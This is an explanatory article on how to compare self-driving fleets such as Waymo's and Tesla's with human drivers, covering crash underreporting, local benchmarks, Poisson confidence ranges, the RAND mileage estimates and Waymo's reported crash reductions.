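Underreporting skews comparisons between human drivers and automated fleets because it lowers only the human crash count. Automated cars record every bump, and the Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes that most drivers would never mention to anyone. Comparing a fleet's full record with police records of human crashes therefore makes humans look better than they are. As early as 2016, *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues), a study of the Google project that became Waymo, examined police-reported and unreported crashes separately.

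But too large a correction makes the fleet look safer than it is compared with human drivers, and nobody knows the right correction for minor crashes. In release notes for its data, Waymo (2025) calls the human figure for crashes with any damage the "least trustworthy benchmark available" and says it will stop publishing that comparison. Another reason was the $1,000 threshold that NHTSA introduced in 2025, which no human crash dataset uses. Waymo had already dropped police-reported crashes from its main page, partly because California's police records systematically miss crashes without injuries.

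### From dents to deaths

More serious crashes are better recorded, but they are also much rarer. The table uses NHTSA's 2024 crash counts and the National Safety Council's figures for the vehicles involved, and does not correct for underreporting.

| Police-reported crashes (US, 2024) | Crashes per million miles | Crashed vehicles per million miles | Miles per crashed vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
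| Any | 1.88 | 3.32 | 301,000 |
| Nonfatal injury | 0.51 | 0.93 | 1.07 million |
| Fatal | 0.011 | 0.017 | 59 million |

The fatality figures also depend on whether you count crashes, vehicles or people. In 2024 there were 1.10 fatal crashes, 1.69 vehicles in fatal crashes and 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. News reports nearly always use the death rate. A fleet whose cars were in 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles would look worse than human drivers when compared with the death rate, even though its cars were in fatal crashes less often than the average vehicle.

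Police records are less likely to miss an injury the more severe it is. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that these records miss 34% of people with minor injuries, 27% of those with moderate injuries and 6% of those with serious injuries. They assume that police learn of nearly all injuries worse than these. Correcting for underreporting raises the national injury rate by about half, from 0.93 to 1.4 crashed vehicles per million miles. The fatal rate needs no correction.

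Air bag deployments and serious injuries fall between the common crashes and the fatal ones. Waymo publishes human benchmarks for both, covering the five areas where it has driven most. Human drivers there are in 1.61 crashes per million miles in which an air bag goes off in any vehicle, and 1.06 in which one goes off in their own vehicle. They are in 0.21 crashes per million miles that kill or seriously injure someone, or one per 4.8 million miles. These rates are for passenger vehicles on city streets, so they aren't directly comparable to the national figures.

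Air bag deployment is a more objective sign of a bad crash than a police officer's opinion of someone's injuries, because an air bag either deploys or it doesn't. However, nobody has estimated how many air bag crashes go unreported, so Waymo doesn't correct for underreporting. If anything, this makes human drivers look slightly better.

Many injuries that police record as serious are minor or moderate. Officers without medical training assign each injury a letter code at the roadside. Blincoe and colleagues compared these codes with medical assessments of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Of those whose injuries police had coded as incapacitating, 32% had only minor injuries and another 31% had moderate ones. About a quarter of the people police recorded as unhurt were injured. The data are from the 1980s, but the coding system is still in use. Waymo requests the police reports on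 its own worst crashes and applies the same codes, so the errors should affect its figures and those for human drivers in similar ways.

The death rate for human driving also changes from year to year. It rose from 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021, then fell to 1.19 in 2024. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) projects 36,640 deaths for 2025, about 6.7% fewer than in 2024. A self-driving fleet would look safer compared with the 2021 rate than with the 2024 rate.

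Some of the changes in crash figures come from how the data are collected. NHTSA counts every fatal crash but estimates the others from a sample of police reports. In 2016 it switched to a new sampling system, and its estimate of injury crashes rose 23% in a year. Blincoe and colleagues attribute a spike in that year's injury figures to problems starting up the system.

### Where people drive

Crash rates vary widely from place to place, which the national average doesn't show. In 2023 Mississippi had 1.79 deaths per 100 million miles and Massachusetts had 0.56. Cities differ at least as much in Waymo's human benchmarks, which measure crashed vehicles per million miles.

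| Human drivers in | Any reported injury | Air bag deployed in any vehicle | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.32 | 0.10 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.23 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.32 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta area | 6.44 | 2.77 | 0.22 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.93 | 0.39 |

Human drivers in San Francisco are in injury crashes 3.4 times as often as those in Phoenix, and nearly five times as often as the corrected national average of 1.4 per million miles. A self-driving car with three injury crashes per million miles would have more of them than the typical driver in Phoenix, less than half as many as the typical driver in San Francisco, and about twice as many as the national average.

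The cities also rank differently depending on the type of crash. San Francisco's injury rate is about double Austin's, but Austin has more air bag deployments per mile. One possible reason is that San Francisco has more pedestrians and cyclists, whom a slow car can injure without setting off an air bag. Police forces may also differ in how readily they record a sore neck as an injury.

Each injury benchmark includes a national correction for underreporting. Without it, the San Francisco benchmark would be about 4.6 and the Phoenix one about 1.3. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary between cities, so applying the national correction everywhere could overstate the human injury crash rate in one city and understate it in another.

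These benchmarks build on *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023), by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. The method combines state crash records with estimates of miles driven in the same counties, and keeps only passenger vehicles. Waymo also adjusts the result for where in each city its cars drive, because denser districts have more crashes. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the public estimates of miles driven are yearly averages.

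The type of road also matters, and the benchmarks in the table exclude freeways. Blincoe and colleagues attribute 53% of the economic cost of US crashes in 2019 to crashes at intersections and 12% to crashes on interstate highways. Waymo estimates that if humans had driven the same miles as its cars, about two-fifths of their injury crashes would have been collisions between vehicles at intersections.

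A freeway has no traffic lights or left turns across oncoming traffic, so a driver who stays on one avoids most of the crashes that happen at lights and turns. A national average mixes freeway driving with driving on other roads, so it is too strict a standard for a robotaxi that only uses city streets and too lenient for a system that people use mainly on freeways. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues address this by calculating separate human benchmarks for freeways in several urban areas.

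The national average death rate is an especially poor guide to city driving, since 41% of the people who died on US roads in 2024 died in rural areas. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues calculated fatal crash rates for the 50 most populous US urban areas, broken down by type of crash, type of road and time.

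### Which human driver?

The benchmarks so far describe everyone on the road, including drunk drivers, teenagers and people looking at their phones. In 2023, drivers aged 15 to 20 made up 5.1% of licensed drivers but 8.9% of those in fatal crashes. Waymo argues that the average for all drivers is the right standard for measuring how a new technology changes road safety, because researchers judged earlier inventions such as automatic emergency braking the same way. Drivers as a whole are also the only group for which public data cover both crashes and miles.

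Even the average depends on which vehicles we include. According to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*, motorcycles accounted for less than 1% of the miles Americans traveled in 2024, but 6,228 motorcyclists died, which is 16% of all road deaths. Without motorcyclist deaths and motorcycle miles, the national death rate falls from 1.19 to about 1.0 per 100 million miles. The lower rate is a better measure of the risk to people in cars and on foot. But many motorcyclists die in collisions with cars, and a measure of how safely cars are driven should include those deaths.

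#### A sober driver

Many people think a self-driving car should have to be safer than a sober driver. About 30% of US road deaths in 2024 happened in crashes where a driver was over the legal alcohol limit of 0.08. Cutting the human death rate by 30% to estimate the rate for sober drivers would go too far, because sober people also die in those crashes, and a drunk driver can hit an automated car as easily as any other.

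A better method is to count drivers. Of the roughly 56,000 drivers in fatal crashes in 2024, NHTSA estimates that 11,367 were over the legal alcohol limit. Removing them lowers the rate by about a fifth, from 1.69 to about 1.34 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The true sober rate would be slightly higher because this calculation still includes the miles people drove drunk, but nobody has good figures for those miles.

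Removing drunk drivers makes less difference to the rate of less serious crashes. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that alcohol caused 33% of road deaths in 2019 but only about 8% of nonfatal injuries. The average driver's nonfatal injury rate is therefore not much worse than a sober driver's, while the gap in death rates is larger.

#### An attentive driver

Distraction is harder to remove from the figures. Blincoe and colleagues attribute 10,546 deaths and 1.3 million injuries in 2019 to crashes with a distracted driver, about 29% of each total, and they think the true share is probably higher. NHTSA's yearly count of deaths in crashes affected by distraction is much lower. It fell by 75, or 2.3%, in 2024, which implies a total of about 3,200.

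The large gap exists because an officer can test a driver's breath but has no equivalent test for whether the driver was looking at the road. We would also need to know how many miles people drive attentively, which no public source records. Dividing drivers into attentive and distracted groups would not solve the problem, because nearly everyone is attentive for only part of a trip. Waymo instead simulates a sober driver whose eyes are on the road, which lets it compare reactions in a particular conflict but does not produce a crash rate.

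#### A driver in a new car

Robotaxis are much newer than the average car and have modern brakes and sensors, so some of their advantage over the average human driver may come from the car rather than the driving software. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those of all drivers and of people driving the latest generation of cars.

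*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring automated cars, summarizes results showing that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than drivers in general and 86% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. It had 92% and 90% fewer injury claims, respectively.

If Waymo's rate of property-damage claims is 12% of the general rate and 14% of the new-car rate, then people in new cars have about 14% fewer of these claims than drivers in general. The same calculation gives about 20% fewer injury claims. These figures are rough, because small rounding differences in the original percentages would change them by several points. People who buy new cars may also drive differently from everyone else, so we can't credit the whole difference to the cars.

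Insurance claims have the advantage of not depending on a police report. However, Swiss Re used claims that other people made against the driver, which are not the same as crashes. A motorist who is hit from behind at a red light, for example, would not usually face a claim.

#### A ride-hail driver

A robotaxi replaces an Uber or Lyft driver more directly than it replaces a commuter. Ride-hail drivers stop at busy curbs and spend their time where passengers are, but they also get a lot of practice, so it isn't obvious whether they should crash more or less than other drivers.

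When Cruise was running robotaxis in San Francisco, it wanted to know how often human drivers crash. Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied this for the company in 2023, working with General Motors and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. They used data from 5.6 million miles driven by human ride-hail drivers in a city, and Cruise adopted the resulting crash rate as its main human benchmark. The study was "naturalistic", meaning that the researchers recorded ordinary driving instead of relying on police reports. Their rate therefore includes minor bumps that police records miss, so it isn't directly comparable with a police-reported rate.

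Cruise and its parent company supported the work and had an interest in the result. Waymo says there is still no public, verifiable source of crash and mileage data for taxi and ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Researchers have made narrower comparisons, including one from 2024 that used Uber drivers in San Francisco.

The ride-hail study also covers too little driving to reliably estimate the rate of serious crashes. At San Francisco's benchmark rates, 5.6 million miles would produce about 38 crashes with a reported injury but only two with a serious injury or a death, so one more or one fewer of those two would change the serious-injury rate by half.

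## How many miles does it take to show that a car is safer than a person?

The number of miles depends on the kind of crash, how much safer the car is and how sure we want to be. If a car is far safer than human drivers, two million miles can be enough to show that it has fewer injury crashes. Showing a reduction in deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions. All of these figures come from the same statistics, which describe how much a count of rare events varies by chance.

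### How much luck matters

Suppose a car's true rate is two crashes per million miles, and it drives a million miles. It will average two crashes over many such trials, but in any one trial it may have none or five. If every mile carries the same small risk, and a crash on one mile doesn't change the risk on the next, the number of crashes follows a Poisson distribution. For a car with a true rate of λ crashes per mile that drives N miles, the chance of exactly k crashes is:

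e^(−λN) × (λN)^k ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and λN is the expected number of crashes. If that number is two, the car has a 14% chance of no crashes and a 5% chance of five or more.

A fleet with no crashes is the simplest case, because the formula reduces to e^(−λN), the probability of a clean record over N miles if the true crash rate is λ. Statisticians usually treat a rate as implausible if this probability is below 5%. Setting e^(−λN) to 0.05 gives λN ≈ 3, so the upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence, is about three crashes per N miles. This is called the "rule of three".

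Waymo's record in Atlanta shows why the rule is useful. Its cars had no crashes there that killed or seriously injured anyone, which its safety page lists as a 100% reduction. But they had driven only 8.6 million miles, so the upper limit on their rate of such crashes is 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22.

When there have been some crashes, the same reasoning gives a range. These are the usual 95% ranges, which leave out 2.5% at each end:

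| Crashes counted | True average could plausibly be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 30 | 20 to 43 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

The precision of a measured crash rate depends on the number of crashes, and miles matter only because they produce crashes. A fleet with three crashes could have a true rate nearly three times its observed rate, whether it drove 300,000 miles or 300 million.

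### Tesla's 380,000 miles

In July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy told investors that Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without human supervision, in six cities, with "zero notable incidents" (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

By the rule of three, 380,000 miles without a police-reportable crash is consistent with a true rate of up to 7.9 crashes per million miles. Human drivers are in about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Tesla's cars could crash more than twice as often as people and still have this record. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would average 1.25 such crashes over that distance and would have none 29% of the time. Tesla would need about 910,000 miles without such a crash to show that its cars crash less often than people.

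The word "notable" weakens the claim further, because Elluswamy did not define it and said that any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary". The human figure includes drivers who were hit while stationary, so a fair comparison has to include those crashes, which are also a large share of the total. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an air bag. In at least 36 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo that had stopped.

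None of this means that Tesla's robotaxis are dangerous. We would expect this record from a very safe fleet, but an average fleet would quite often have the same record.

### The RAND calculation

The best-known estimate of the miles needed comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization. They asked how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety relative to the US traffic death rate, then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

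The most favorable case is a fleet that never kills anyone. If the chance of a death on any mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. Setting that to 5%, for 95% confidence, and solving for n gives 275 million miles. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. The requirement falls to 64 million miles at 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, and rises to 422 million at 99%.

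A real fleet will eventually be in a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure its death rate to within 20%. The typical random variation in a Poisson count is its square root, so the 95% margin of error on x deaths, as a fraction of the count, is about 1.96 divided by the square root of x. Getting that down to 20% takes 96 deaths. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before 96 people died.

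Proving an improvement is even harder. If the fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one, 5 billion miles would give only a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance, known as statistical power, to 80% takes 11 billion miles. If the true improvement is only 5%, it takes 215 billion.

| Miles needed (95% confidence) | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
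|---|---|---|---|
| No events at all, to show the rate is no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a true 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They calculated that 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo launched its driverless service after far less driving and collected most of its miles with paying passengers on board. In the first half of 2026 it was adding about 17 million miles a month, a rate that would cover 275 million miles in 16 months.

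The human death rate has fallen, so a fleet now has to drive further to show that it is safer. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, released in November 2026, gives a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of the year, which raises the required distance from 275 million miles to 294 million. The full-year rate will probably be somewhat higher, since more people died in the second half of 2025 than in the first.

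The other problem is that Kalra and Paddock counted deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. In 2024, 1.42 vehicles were in fatal crashes for every death. If that ratio still holds, the newest human rate is about 1.45 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and a fleet with no fatal crashes would need to drive 207 million miles to show that its rate is lower.

### Why some questions settle sooner

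It takes fewer miles to show an improvement in common crashes than in rare ones, because common crashes provide more data per mile. Large improvements also take fewer miles to show than small ones. A fleet that is 5% safer than human drivers can easily look worse by chance, but a fleet that is only as safe as human drivers will rarely look 80% safer by chance.

Kalra and Paddock's formula for proving an improvement uses an approximation that fails when a fleet has few crashes, so the table below uses exact Poisson probabilities, with the same 95% confidence and 80% power. The human rates in the first three rows are Waymo's benchmarks for the areas where it drives, and the last row uses the national figure above.

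| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed if the fleet has half as many | Miles needed if it has 80% fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 5.2 million | 1.7 million |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 12 million | 3.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 93 million | 30 million |
| Death | 0.0145 | 1.3 billion | 434 million |

When the RAND report came out, Paddock said in a statement printed in Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety. That was right for deaths and for modest improvements, but too pessimistic for injuries if the cars proved much safer than people.

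When we compare a few hundred million Waymo miles with the billions that people drive in the same cities, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the Waymo miles. Waymo illustrates this with an earlier count of 34 air bag crashes in 71.1 million miles, which it compared with human drivers over 17.8 billion miles. The random error on a count is roughly one divided by the square root of the count, so it is about 17% for the 34 Waymo crashes and 0.6% for the 29,000 or so human ones. With only 100 million human miles, the combined error would rise from 17% to about 19%. Waymo found that the difference would remain statistically significant even with 10 million human miles.

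More miles of human driving data don't correct a bias in the data, however. If police miss a third of injury crashes, the human rate based on their reports will be a third too low, whether it covers 100 million miles or 3 trillion. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, and said this made their mileage figures too low.

### Deaths in Waymo's record

A fleet with no deaths would need to drive 294 million miles to show that it is safer than human drivers, measured against the newest death rate, or 207 million measured against the rate of vehicles in fatal crashes. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 fall between the two, but neither threshold applies any longer because Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes.

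*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study of federal crash reports, found no fatal crash involving a Level 4 vehicle between July 2021 and December 2024. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in 2018, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The record from 2021 to 2024 was weak evidence at the time that the vehicles were safer than human drivers, because Waymo drove about 39 million driverless miles in 2024, and human drivers covering that distance would have about an even chance of avoiding a fatal crash.

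At least two followed in 2025:

- On January 19, a Tesla traveling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and one person died. This account comes from Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents.
- On September 14, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian during a right turn. Another vehicle hit the rider less than a second later and drove off, as Boing Boing (2025) reported.

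Neither death appears to have been the Waymo's fault. Both deaths still belong in the count, because the human figures also include drivers who did nothing wrong.

There is no official count of fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes involving a death or serious injury than the human benchmark, a 95% reduction, which implies that its cars were in three such crashes. So at most three were fatal, unless Waymo has left out a case because it couldn't get the police report.

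Human drivers at the national rate would have been in about 3.9 fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. They would have had two or fewer about 25% of the time, and three or fewer about 45% of the time. Waymo had two, which is better than average, but luck could easily explain the difference. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 2.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, against 1.45 for human drivers. We can be fairly confident that Waymo's rate is no more than about twice the human rate, but we can't yet say that it is lower. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate fatality comparison.

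The national rate is also only a rough yardstick for city streets, so a comparison with local rates could come out differently.

If Waymo has been in two fatal crashes so far, it would need to reach about 434 million miles without another to show that it beats the national rate. If it has been in three, it would need 535 million, and each further fatal crash adds about 100 million. Another may already have happened. CBS Texas' *Man dies after being hit by car* reports a death in Dallas in August 2026. According to police, a car hit a man and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. We can't simply add this death to the count, because it came after the mileage cutoff and Waymo's total doesn't include any Dallas miles.

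A company that checks its record every few months and announces success the first time it passes a threshold like this has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Waymo says that it publishes its benchmarks and methods in advance, and runs each comparison only when earlier calculations suggest that there is enough data. This should reduce the chance of a false success by limiting the number of early checks.

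### Changing software and shared flaws

The Poisson calculation assumes that the same car drives every mile, but Waymo has changed its software and vehicles many times. Its total therefore combines the records of many versions, some of which no longer exist.

Waymo replies that its mileage has grown so fast that recent versions account for most of the total. About 37% of its driverless miles were driven in the first half of 2026. It also points out that researchers studying automatic emergency braking often combine systems from several manufacturers. Both points are reasonable if we want to know how the service has performed overall, but neither is enough to establish whether the latest release is safe.

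How soon a bad release would show up in the data depends on the type of crash. At 17 million miles a month, Waymo's cars are in about 11 injury crashes a month. If an update doubled that rate, there would be about 23, and the company could see the change within weeks. Waymo's cars have been in three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, which at the current mileage would mean about one every five months. If an update doubled that rate, it could take more than a year to distinguish the change from chance. Waymo therefore relies on testing each release before deployment, rather than on crash statistics, to catch this kind of problem.

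The calculation also assumes that crashes are independent. The miles don't all have to be equally dangerous, because a mixture of easy and hard roads still produces a Poisson count as long as one crash doesn't make another more likely. A fleet can break this assumption in a way that separate human drivers rarely do, because its cars all run the same software and may fail together. Understanding AI reports that robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan in early April 2026, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have resulted.

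If crashes come in clusters, the true uncertainty is larger than the Poisson formula gives. If they always came in pairs, Waymo's 34 air bag crashes would amount to only 17 independent events, and the margin of error would be about 40% wider. The upper limit would then be about 54 crashes, still well below the 117 predicted by the human benchmark. The result for deaths is already inconclusive, and clustering would make it less certain. No statistical correction can account for a flaw that the cars share but that has not yet caused a crash.

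### Do serious injuries predict deaths?

Because deaths are so rare, they can be estimated from serious injuries, but only if the share of serious crashes that kill someone is the same for automated cars as for people. In that case, if Waymo has 95% fewer crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, it should have about 95% fewer fatal ones.

The little evidence we have suggests that Waymo's serious crashes may be more likely to be fatal than human drivers'. Dividing the national fatal crash rate by Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes suggests that about 7% of human drivers' serious crashes are fatal. At least two of Waymo's three serious crashes appear to have been fatal. If each had a 7% chance of being fatal, two or more of the three would be fatal only about 1% of the time. This is only a warning sign, because the 7% mixes national and city figures and three crashes are very few.

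Waymo could have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers but a much smaller advantage in fatal ones. A plausible reason is that when a car avoids most of the crashes it could cause, the crashes it still has are mainly caused by other people. These may be deadlier than average, as when a driver hits a line of stopped cars at 95 miles per hour.

Waymo argues that its cars are built to avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, including speeding, drunk driving and distraction. That is true of the cars themselves, but a drunk or speeding driver can still hit one.

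### Using earlier evidence

The methods described so far use only a fleet's own record on one type of crash. Bayesian statistics can include other evidence. The analyst starts with a prior, a range of plausible crash rates with a probability for each, and updates it as miles and crashes accumulate.

For Poisson counts, the prior can conveniently be written as a number of imaginary crashes over some distance, which are added to the real data. A cautious analyst might start with one fatal crash in 69 million miles, the average rate for human drivers. This vague prior gives a 63% chance that the fleet is safer than human drivers. Adding Waymo's two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles raises the chance to 87%. With three fatal crashes, it would rise only to 73%.

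An optimist might use the serious-injury record and simulations to justify a prior equivalent to two fatal crashes in 690 million miles, 80% below the human rate. The chance that Waymo is safer than human drivers is then above 99.9%, but that conclusion comes from the prior, which already put the chance above 99.9% before we counted any of Waymo's fatal crashes.

The argument is therefore about how good the earlier evidence is. Waymo's most direct evidence on deaths comes from a simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids mistakes that kill people today, but much weaker evidence about mistakes that only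 an automated car would make, because the sample contained only crashes that people had caused.

Kalra and Paddock recommended this kind of supplement in 2016, along with virtual testing, staged scenarios and small pilot services. They warned that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale, and argued that regulators should plan to revise their rules as evidence came in.

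## Does Waymo's own data show fewer crashes than human drivers?

Waymo's data shows 82% fewer injury crashes than the company estimates human drivers would have had. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 183 crashes in which someone reported an injury. Waymo's own researchers estimate that human drivers would have been in about 1,024 over the same distance in the same areas. The 183 crashes come from reports that Waymo had to file with the federal government, so the result depends mostly on how the researchers estimated the 1,024.

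### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo starts its comparison with the driverless miles it publishes for each of the five areas covered. Other companies do not publish their mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers.

Next, Waymo counts its crashes, using the reports it files under the Standing General Order. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, and those in which the Waymo was standing in a legal parking space. Police databases, the source of the human figures, don't count such cars as crashed vehicles either. Waymo then sorts the remaining crashes by outcome, and one crash can have several:

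- **Any injury:** the federal report lists an injury to anyone in the crash, inside or outside the Waymo.
- **Air bag:** an air bag went off in any of the vehicles. Waymo also checks its video in case one deployed in a third vehicle that the report doesn't cover.
- **Serious injury or worse:** the police report says that someone died or had an incapacitating injury.

Fault plays no part in the count.

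Waymo compares its crash rates with county benchmarks for human drivers, which Scanlon and colleagues developed for passenger vehicles on surface streets. It raises the human injury-crash rate by 47% to account for the 32% of injury crashes that police never record, but it makes no such correction for air bag or serious-injury crashes.

Waymo then adjusts these rates for where its cars drive in each city, using the method from *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024). The method divides the city into map cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles Waymo drives there.

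Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs. Their average is three. If Waymo does half its driving downtown, the fair comparison is with a human rate of four.

When Waymo first applied this method, in October 2024, the human benchmark rose by 18% for air bag crashes and 29% for injury crashes, according to the release notes Waymo (2025) publishes with its data. A higher benchmark makes Waymo look better. The adjustment is still right if the cars do spend more time on dangerous streets, and Waymo publishes the mileage and human crash figures for each cell so that others can check it.

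### From counts to a percentage

The table shows the calculation for injury crashes. The expected number is the human crash rate multiplied by Waymo's miles in that area, and the Waymo counts are calculated from its published percentages.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Crashes expected of humans | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
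| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 180 | 52 | 0.56 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 553 | 55 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 167 | 58 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 68 | 11 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Atlanta area | 8.6 | 6.44 | 56 | 7 | 0.81 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 0.67 | 82% |

Waymo's 183 crashes are 82% fewer than the 1,024 expected at the human rate. By the Poisson formula, a count of 183 is consistent with a true average between 157 and 212, so the reduction is between 79% and 85%. Uncertainty in the human rate adds almost nothing to this range.

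The range allows only for chance, not for errors in the benchmark, and Waymo acknowledges that it has no straightforward way to put a margin of error on the correction for unreported injuries. Without that correction, human drivers would have had about 697 injury crashes and the reduction falls to 74%. If we also undo the adjustment for location, assuming that it still adds 29%, the expected number falls to 540 and the reduction to 66%.

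The results vary by city mainly because the human injury rate does. Waymo's injury rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in every city, while the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. Waymo compares best with human drivers in San Francisco, although its own rate there is only average for the company.

San Francisco therefore has a large influence on the overall figure. It accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the crashes expected of human drivers. Outside San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 128 injury crashes against an expected 471, a reduction of 73%. Los Angeles has the smallest reduction, but even there it is between 55% and 74% after allowing for chance.

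The same calculation gives these results for the three main outcomes:

| Outcome | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of humans | Reduction | Range due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Air bag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

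The air bag result is probably the most reliable of the three because it is based on far more crashes than the serious-injury result and doesn't need the correction for unreported injuries.

### How the results have changed

Waymo's researchers published their first full comparison with human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and Chen, 2023), which covers the 7.1 million miles the cars had driven without a driver through October 2023. The cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, or about three in all. Waymo (2023) announced that this was 85% fewer than human drivers would have had, and that the cars had 57% fewer police-reported crashes.

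The later journal version reported reductions of 80% and 55%, according to a summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A shift of that size is unsurprising with so little data. Human drivers would have had about 20 injury crashes over the same distance, so each additional Waymo crash lowers the reduction by five percentage points. The difference between three crashes and 20 was still too large to be explained by chance.

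The same team's *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025. That was enough driving to also test air bag and serious-injury crashes, and Waymo's rate was significantly lower for all three outcomes. Of the eleven crash types the team compared, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (range 87% to 99%). None of the eleven types was significantly more common for Waymo.

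Since then, Waymo has reported new results on its safety data page every few months. The figures for December 2025 come from its announcement at 170 million miles, and those for March 2026 come from its June update (Waymo, 2026).

| Data through | Driverless miles | Serious injury or worse | Air bag in any vehicle | Any reported injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
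| March 2026 | 220 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The steady rise in the serious-injury figure doesn't mean that the cars have become safer. At the current human rate, all three percentages are what we would get if Waymo's cars had been in three serious-injury crashes by December and none in the following six months. A fleet averaging three such crashes per 170 million miles would go another 100 million miles without one about 17% of the time by chance.

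At the end of 2025 Waymo calculated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days, while driving more than 4 million miles a week. This is consistent with the crash rates. Human drivers would have 0.21 such crashes per million miles, compared with 0.01 for Waymo, so over 4 million miles Waymo prevents about 0.8 crashes a week.

### Which crashes Waymo avoids

The crash types show where the savings come from. These are the injury crashes through June 2026:

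| Crash type | Expected of humans | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
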